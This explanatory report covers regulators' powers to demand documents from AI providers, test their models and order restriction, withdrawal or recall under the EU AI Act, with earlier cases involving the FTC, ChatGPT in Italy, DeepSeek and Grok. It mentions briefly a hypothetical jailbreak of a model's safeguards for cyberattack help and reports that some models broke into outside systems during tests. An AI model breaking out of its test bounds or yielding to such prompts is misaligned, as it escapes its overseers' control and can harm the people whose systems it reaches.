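# Regulatory powers to demand documents, test AI models and take them off the market

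## What the three powers are and how they differ from a fine

A government that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) can fine a company that breaks the rules. It may also have three powers over the company's records and products. A regulator with these powers can demand technical documents, test an AI model or appoint experts to test it, and order the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, all three powers over large AI models. The Commission's AI Office does this work and began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

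To illustrate what each power does, suppose the AI Office suspects that users can use prompts to get around the safeguards on GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, and get help with a cyberattack.

The Office could begin with a document demand, known in EU law as a "request for information". It would ask OpenAI for the documentation the company must keep on the model, and for anything else the Office needs to judge whether OpenAI is meeting its duties. Under Article 91 in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. OpenAI's lawyers could reply for it, but OpenAI would remain responsible for any errors.

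If the documents did not settle the matter, the Office could run a model evaluation, which tests what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Its own staff or independent experts would try to get GPT-5 to give the forbidden help. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access for this purpose, ranging from ordinary queries to the source code. Sending questions only shows testers how the model answers them, but if they can also alter the model, they may find out what it could do without its safeguards.

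If the safeguards turned out to be weak, the Commission could ask OpenAI under Article 93 to repair them, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine, so in practice it works much like an order. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could go as far as a recall "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

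### Models, systems and providers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, made up of one or more models and other parts, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The distinction matters because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities police most AI systems (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Where one company makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system as well.

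A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many different products. Marcelin gives GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2025) gives a rough test of generality, which is whether a model has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data without human labelling.

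Article 3 of the European Commission's text defines a provider as a company or other body that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The provider does not need an office in Europe. A company that builds its model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot to Europeans has generally placed the model on the market too, even if it does not sell the model separately.

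Some general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society at large. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model that acts autonomously. A model is classed as carrying systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or if the Commission designates it on other grounds, such as its number of users. Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

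### Hosted access and downloaded weights

A provider can let people use a model while keeping the weights on computers that the provider runs or rents. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends a query through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another, and only the answer comes back. Because every query passes through those computers, the provider can refuse some requests, block some customers, replace the model with a newer version or switch it off. An order addressed to the provider can therefore affect every user.

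An order to take a model off the market may affect more users than the regulator named. In June 2026, a US export control directive, an order limiting who may receive a technology, barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An order can stop new downloads from the provider's own page, but it has little effect on existing copies, which work without any connection to the provider. The people who hold these copies, whom the provider may not know, can pass them on, train them further or remove the safeguards. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance that measures may be harder to apply once a model is released, and that providers of open models with systemic risk may therefore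 have to address the risks before release.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and certain technical information public, does not have to draw up the usual technical documentation for the authorities unless the model carries systemic risk. If the AI Office demands this documentation for an exempt model, it may find that none exists, but it can still ask for other information it needs to check compliance.

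Even a hosted AI system cannot always be shut off at a single point. Perez argues that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional practice, and that the image of a red button is misleading. Several companies may share control over an AI agent, so halting it at one point may leave the activity running at another. A regulator that orders the model's maker to act still has to find out who else is running the model, and where.

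### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

A restriction limits where, to whom or in what form a provider may supply a model. Cornelißen notes that it could mean particular versions or functions are unavailable in the EU while the rest are still offered. A withdrawal stops further supply on a market. A recall applies to what users already have, which must go back to the provider or stop working. If a faulty toaster is withdrawn, shops stop selling it but people still have the ones they bought, and a recall tries to get those back.

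The difference between withdrawal and recall is less clear for AI models, partly because the Act doesn't define either word for them. Article 3 defines the withdrawal and recall "of an AI system". Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain off the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. Deployers are people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. Article 93 applies the same verbs to models, and the Act doesn't define restriction at all. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but both definitions in the amended *Article 3* still cover only systems.

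If the definitions are carried over to a hosted model, withdrawal and recall become nearly the same, because nobody outside the provider holds a copy and ending all access ends both supply and use. A provider might, however, close the model to new customers and keep serving existing ones. Arguably that would not be enough for a withdrawal, since "making available" in the Act includes supply for use, and a hosted service supplies the model again with every query. But the text does not settle the point.

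It is unclear what a recall of an open-weight model could require. The definition of a recall for AI systems depends on what a measure aims to achieve, so a provider might comply by removing the files and asking everyone to delete their copies, even if few did. The provider might also have to do more, but the wording doesn't specify how much. Many models also go to "downstream providers", companies that build them into their own products. Doing so does not by itself make these companies deployers, and the definitions don't settle whether a model's recall would oblige them to shut those products down.

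Withdrawal and recall are hard to apply to a model still in testing, because they presuppose that someone has supplied the product. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models in research and development before they reach the market. Yet several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties on advanced models run from the start of their main training until their retirement. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply during testing, because the Act is product legislation and its central concepts concern the market. The Commission has a reasonable case on the duties, since providers must assess risks that stem from a model's development. It is less clear what a recall would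 mean before anyone outside the company has received the model.

### How one power leads to the next

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers as a sequence designed to escalate, with document demands as the foundation. Without the provider's files, testers would have to guess which weaknesses to look for and which safeguards the provider believes it has installed. Test results then give the Commission grounds for an order that it can defend in court. The Office has started with document demands, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

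The law itself sets parts of the sequence. The Office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance only if the information from a document demand is insufficient. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". But the Office may test a model to investigate systemic risk without first demanding documents, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall also does not require an earlier evaluation, and its general test is only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Under this wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal based on documents alone, although it would have more trouble showing that the withdrawal was necessary.

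The Office may open a structured dialogue, which means formal talks with the provider, before taking any of these steps. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the talks to take measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A provider may well prefer this to an order because it can draft the promise itself.

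Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether the provider broke one of its duties, failed to answer a document demand or answered it misleadingly, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored a requested measure. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

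### Orders and fines

A fine punishes past conduct. Before imposing one, the Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its defence. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This process takes time, and the fine alone does not take the model off the market or fix its safeguards.

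An order changes what the provider may do next. Article 93 does not require intent or negligence, and under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules, the Commission can request measures before it opens any proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market with an interim measure, a temporary order that comes before a full finding. Companies can challenge orders as well as fines, since the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site. Still, the two instruments depend on each other. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model in OpenAI's data centres, and if a provider defied an order, the sanction in the Act would be a fine.

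The argument that these powers can matter more than one-off fines starts from this difference. A rich provider can pay a fine out of its revenue and continue as before. If it is ordered to leave the EU market, it loses sales for as long as the order lasts, and the order can cut users off from a dangerous model during a legal dispute. The regulator can also learn from documents and tests what a model can do, which it would not learn from a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, regards market restriction as one of the strongest tools in the Act. He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that a provider can say it has dealt with the problem, or shut down the model and use a different one.

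## 2019 to early 2026: Stopping AI products under laws not written for AI

Before the AI Act's rules on large models took effect, a regulator that wanted to stop an AI product had to use an older law. The US regulator relied on consumer protection law, Italy and South Korea on data protection law, and Indonesia and Malaysia on rules about online content. Under these laws a regulator had to show that a company had misled its users, mishandled personal data or spread unlawful images, but not that its model was dangerous. The choice of law also affected how much of the product an order could cover.

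### Deleting a model as well as its data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of that ban, so its other remedies matter more. In 2019 it began ordering companies that had obtained data by deception to destroy the algorithms made from that data, as well as the data itself.

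It first did this in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. The app developer Aleksandr Kogan had collected the data in 2014 through a personality quiz. Only 270,000 people downloaded the quiz, but it let Kogan gather information on up to 87 million of their Facebook friends, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. In July 2019 Kogan and the consultancy's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted settlements that required them to destroy the information and, in the words of the FTC's later opinion, "algorithms derived from such information". Cambridge Analytica did not contest the case. In December 2019 the five commissioners unanimously ordered it to delete the data and everything it had made from them, including "equations and algorithms", and to name everyone it had shared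 them with, the law firm Hunton reports.

Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt, so the FTC's order had little business left to stop. Facebook's penalty in the same affair was a $5 billion settlement, according to The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in 'deceptive practices' with Facebook data mining*.

The FTC's next deletion order applied to a working product. Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, which it sold to businesses under another name, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that the FTC proposed in January 2021 and later made final, the company paid no fine but had to ask for consent before using facial recognition.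 It also had to delete former users' photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads, according to the FTC's announcement.

Deleting the model matters because training transfers much of the value of the data into it. A face recognition model trained on a million photos works just as well after the company deletes the photos. A company that can keep the model may therefore treat a fine as the price of the data, whereas deleting the model takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement an "important course correction" because the agency had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep the resulting algorithms, as MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reports.

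The FTC used the same remedy in several later cases. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. They had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. They also paid a fine of $1.5 million, because the US law on children's online privacy does allow fines for a first breach. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case about a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. It agreed to stop using such systems for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them.

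It can be hard to work out which models such an order covers. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photos and obtained one million of them by deception. Each photo slightly changed many of the same numbers in the model, called weights, so engineers cannot simply remove the effect of the million. The surest remedy is to delete the model and train a new one on the other nine million. But the company may have adapted the model into a second product, used its answers to train a third or sold copies to customers. Those products may contain none of the original photos, and examining their weights will not usually reveal where they came from. The regulator has to rely on the company's training records, which is one reason to demand documents before ordering a deletion.

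None of these four cases involved a general-purpose AI model. A company that had to delete one would lose a far more expensive asset, and the deletion would also affect every business that had built a product on the model.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The other members ratified the order on 8 April.

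The order rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows an authority to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the Garante's reasons. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no way to keep out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. The Garante therefore told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT as soon as it received the order.

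The order formally limited only the use of data. But a chatbot processes personal data whenever someone logs in and types a question, so OpenAI could hardly comply without blocking users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there immediately, as The Decoder (2023) reported on 1 April.

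OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if the company met nine conditions, which it set out in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
- let those people object to this use of their data
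- let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
- let users object to training on their conversations, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

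The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again the same day, according to Fortune (2023). It had been offline for about four weeks. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had given more information to people across Europe and, in some cases, beyond it.

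The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine OpenAI, shows that the company had met some of the conditions only loosely. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and it offered a form for requests. Its age check relied on the date of birth that new users typed in, and it admitted users aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed. The Garante objected to the way OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT but did not require the company to delete or retrain them, which was less than the FTC had required of Everalbum.

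OpenAI complied less well once ChatGPT was back. For the information campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two newspapers and proposed a video, all without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected within days, and in June it judged OpenAI's further proposals inadequate, but it did not block ChatGPT again. This suggests that much of the order's force came from keeping OpenAI out of Italy until it had made the changes, an advantage the Garante gave up before OpenAI had met the last two conditions.

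### What happened to the 15 million euro fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return, and on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €9 million was for failings over the legal basis for training, the information given to the public and age checks. Another €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 data breach. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, was for failing to properly carry out the information campaign the Garante had ordered. The total was about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and the company could have closed the case by paying half within 60 days. The Garante also told it to run a new six-month campaign.

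The Garante found that the main violations had lasted only from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 30 March 2023. But it refused to treat this short duration as a reason for leniency, because the violations had ended only as a result of its earlier urgent order.

OpenAI sued to overturn the fine and the new campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the whole decision and cancelled the guarantee, so OpenAI never had to pay (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante had no authority to impose the fine when it did. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

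The problem was a GDPR rule called the one-stop shop. If a company has its main or only EU base in one member state, that state's authority leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's urgent order, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU base until 15 February 2024. The Garante had begun its penalty proceedings in January 2024. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the recognition, and it sent the Irish authority only the matters it considered ongoing.

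The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires an EU base before the final decision. The court added that authorities should not have to decide whether a violation has ended before they know which of them may hear the case. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

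The court's full reasons became public on 28 May 2026, as PPC Land reported, and lawyers disagree about their effect. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are less sure, arguing in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If Ireland cannot, no authority can punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The court assumed that the case should have gone to Ireland but did not have to decide what Ireland could then do with it.

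The two decisions allow an unusually direct comparison of an order and a fine. The order took ChatGPT offline within about two days and led to visible changes within a month, while the fine came much later and produced no payment. The comparison somewhat favours the order, however, because OpenAI accepted it and no court ever reviewed it. The Garante had issued the order after only ten days, on provisional findings.

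### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was much less cooperative. Its chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante demanded documents from the two companies behind it. The Garante's press release, *IA*, says it asked which personal data they collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis they used it, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores.

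In *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January, two days after its request, it ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used the same legal power as it had against ChatGPT, but the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limit instead of a temporary one and set no conditions for a return. The violations it listed included an incomplete privacy notice available only in English, the storage of data in China without the safeguards EU law requires, and the lack of a legal representative in the EU.

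The Garante also found that Italians could still use DeepSeek that day. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Apple's and Google's stores, which made the service harder for new users to find, but its website still worked and existing users could still log in. The Garante's order covered the website too, but the companies had no representative in the EU and denied that EU law applied to them, so the Garante had few ways to force them to comply. Its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its work published in July 2026, describes the case again but does not mention any agreement with DeepSeek or any lifting of the order.

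South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach. It had found that DeepSeek was not open about passing data to third parties and might be collecting too much data. The commission advised DeepSeek to suspend its app while it fixed these problems, and the company agreed, according to Asia Business Daily (2025). The app disappeared from the Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025.

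The suspension stopped only new downloads. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their smartphones in the fourth week of January, and those who already had the app could keep using it, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The commission could only advise them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information. The website also stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). In the AI Act's terms, this was closer to a partial withdrawal than a recall. The app returned to South Korean app stores at the end of April 2025, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

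Even if DeepSeek had blocked its website in both countries, some people there would still have reached it. A website usually works out a visitor's country from the connection's internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) sends the traffic through a server elsewhere, so a user in Rome can appear to be in Zurich. Most casual users will not bother with a VPN, but anyone determined to use the service can do so cheaply.

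### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Regulators also acted against fake sexual images of real people. In 2025, according to the same summary of its work, the Garante temporarily barred a company in the British Virgin Islands from processing personal data through Clothoff, an app that makes clothed people in photos appear naked. It also warned people that using Clothoff, Grok or ChatGPT to make fake images or recordings of others could be illegal.

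Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users flooded X with sexualised images that Grok had made from photos of real women and, in some cases, children. X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and objected that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse after the images had appeared.

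Both governments wanted safeguards in the product itself. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X gave written commitments. Indonesia made its decision conditional and said it would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

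These blocks covered the whole chatbot, although the complaint concerned one function. They did not depend on xAI's cooperation, because a government can tell internet providers in its own country to stop connecting users to a site. But only the company could change how Grok handled photos. The blocks pressured X to do so, as did investigations and public criticism in several other countries at the time. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change was due to Indonesia and Malaysia.

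### Why some companies obeyed

Regulators could act within days in these cases because they did not have to finish an investigation first. The Garante needed only provisional findings to stop a company from using data, and the company then had to show that it had fixed the problem. This protects users quickly, but a regulator may also take a product away from millions of people on weak evidence.

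A local office gives a regulator someone to question and perhaps assets to seize. OpenAI had no office in Italy in March 2023, and its Irish subsidiary was only days old, but it still obeyed the Garante, apparently mainly because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, which left the authority with little to offer or threaten. DeepSeek did cooperate in South Korea, where it had recently appointed a representative and wanted its app back in the stores.

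A company with a base in the EU can also be harder for a particular country to fine, as the Rome judgment shows. Christakis and Monga apply the judgment's reasoning to DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU base. They argue that if DeepSeek opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending national case would end, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish earlier conduct.

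Urgent orders are less exposed to this problem. The Rome court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still allows any national authority concerned to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority has the lead. These measures can last up to three months. An authority that can no longer fine a company may therefore still be able to take its chatbot offline temporarily.

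### Why an open-weight model cannot be fully recalled

The orders against DeepSeek's chatbot did not restrict the use of its models. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous, and anyone may use and modify them, as the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen points out. Other companies were soon running R1 on their own computers. Microsoft, for example, added it to its Azure cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order.

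The Garante objected to what two Chinese companies were doing with Italians' data and was not trying to recall R1. If an Italian university runs R1 on its own machines, its students' questions never reach DeepSeek, so the objection does not apply. The university has to follow data protection law itself, but the order against DeepSeek does not bind it.

The outcome would be different if a regulator wanted to recall a model because of what it could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A copy on a private computer would be as dangerous as the hosted version, and nobody would be monitoring what users asked it. The regulator would have to find every copy, and many would be in other countries, where the order would have no legal force.

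The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a copy. Users can compress a model, combine it with another or train it further, and then publish the result under a new name. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and published those too. The FTC dealt with a similar problem by ordering companies to delete everything they had derived from the data, but each of those companies could be expected to know what it had built, whereas nobody has a full record of the versions of a model that thousands of strangers have altered.

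A regulator could still make the model harder to get. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and is too large for an ordinary computer, so most of its users rely on a company to run it for them. Orders to cloud companies and download sites could cut off many of these users. But the smaller versions run on a good laptop, and a skilled group can rent computers abroad to run the full one. A recall would therefore be more effective against casual users than against people with a serious reason to keep the model, including anyone who wanted it for an attack.

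## 2021 to 2024: The European Union writes the powers into the AI Act

The regulators who acted against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok had to use laws written for other purposes. When the EU wrote a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, it took the powers to inspect and remove products from the law used to keep dangerous toys and machines out of shops. Terms such as "withdraw" and "recall" come from that older law.

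### Product-safety law as the model

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lists the powers of national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check goods on sale in the EU. The authorities can demand a product's technical files and access to its built-in software. They can also enter a company's premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart.

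If a toy's battery overheats, for example, the authority tests samples and gives the maker a deadline to fix the fault. The maker may have to replace the battery, add a warning or destroy the stock. If the maker does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban sales, or have the toy withdrawn or recalled. When a product poses a serious risk, the authority must ban its sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk. Authorities in other member states presume the finding is correct unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

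This procedure suits AI models less well. A toy bought by an inspector will normally match the others from the same factory, but a company can change a hosted model overnight, so a test may not describe what users get a few days later. Inspectors also judge a toy by its intended and foreseeable use, which is harder to do for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. In 2019 the European Parliament and Council defined "recall" as the return of a product from its end user, which is impossible if the user never had a copy. The AI Act's definition for AI systems therefore adds taking a system out of service or disabling it.

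### How general-purpose models came into the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and closely followed the product-safety model. The proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for, banning a few uses and classing others, such as screening job applicants, as "high-risk". Makers of high-risk systems would have to meet safety requirements before selling them, and national market surveillance authorities would enforce the rules.

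The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It categorized AI systems by their intended use, and a model that can write poems, rank job applicants and explain chemistry has no single intended use. Most duties would therefore have fallen on the company that turned the model into a high-risk product, even though that company might not be able to see the training data or fix the model.

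The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models", a common name for large models at the time. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to keep binding duties, with heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

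The powers over models were added during drafting, as the numbering of a late draft still showed. In the text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the article on alerts from the scientific panel was Article 68h, with a letter so that it would fit between existing articles. It is now Article 90. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, says this makes the best use of expertise at EU level. This exclusivity also avoids the kind of jurisdiction dispute that led to the Garante losing its fine against OpenAI, since no national authority can claim the case.

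Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

### Who can prompt the Commission to act

The European Commission can open an inquiry on its own initiative. It prefers to start informally and calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

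Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain to the Commission, but sets no deadline for it to respond. For example, a Spanish company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model can report the model's provider if it never receives the technical information it needs. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, but not anonymous complaints. The Future of Life Institute thinks downstream providers are well placed to spot violations because they receive documentation and know the model better than most people. But they depend on the provider for their own product, so many may not want to accuse it openly.

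Members of the public can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not breaches of the duties on models. They could therefore complain about ChatGPT but not about GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute suggests taking complaints about models to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account, and may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if the authority needs this for its own work. It is not yet clear whether national authorities will accept complaints about models.

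The scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so a majority is 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it may decide not to.

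### Demanding documents and testing the model

Under Article 91, the Commission could demand OpenAI's description of how it trained and tested GPT-5, as well as records of a particular incident. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for the panel's work, if this is necessary and proportionate.

The power applies only to the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to question a cloud company that hosts the model or a customer who uses it. The provider can also object that a demand goes beyond what the Commission needs. Unlike a product-safety inspector, the Commission has no power under Articles 91 to 93 to enter the provider's offices and search for files, so it depends on the provider to find and hand over the right ones.

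Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office can test any general-purpose model for compliance, but it can investigate systemic risks only in models already classified as posing them. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

The scientific panel can raise an alert about any general-purpose model. If the model is not already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission must designate it as such before the Office can test it for systemic risk. The Commission can do this in response to an alert.

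Article 92 allows access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone reveals little about how a model behaves, because most of its behaviour comes from the weights. The broader wording, "technical means and tools", is therefore more useful than the mention of source code, and the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 list the weights explicitly. Before requesting access, the Office can hold a structured dialogue about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

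### Does a provider have to obey a "request"?

Under Articles 91 and 92, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Article 93, on measures, has no equivalent wording, so the Future of Life Institute relies on Article 53(3), which obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission.

It would be hard to persuade a court that a provider can freely refuse a measure requested under Article 93, because Article 101 punishes providers that intentionally or negligently ignore one. A provider could still argue that a request is not an order by pointing to the amendments of July 2026. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, these distinguish between a "simple request" for information, which a company may decline, and a decision, which it must obey, and the legislators left the word "request" in Article 93. But a company that declines a simple request is not fined.

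### What the Commission can request

In the European Commission's text, Article 93 lets the Commission request that providers take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce systemic risk or take a model off the market. Article 53 sets out providers' basic duties, such as documenting the model, informing downstream providers and having a copyright policy. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk, including incident reports and cybersecurity.

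The omission would matter if OpenAI protected GPT-5's weights badly. Poor security would breach Article 55, but the Commission could not request that OpenAI comply with that article. It could request measures to reduce systemic risk only after an evaluation, and testing the model's answers would reveal little about the security of the weights. The Commission could still fine OpenAI for the breach. Unreported incidents are easier to deal with because the Commission can use Article 91 to demand the missing facts.

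### When the Commission can take a model off the market

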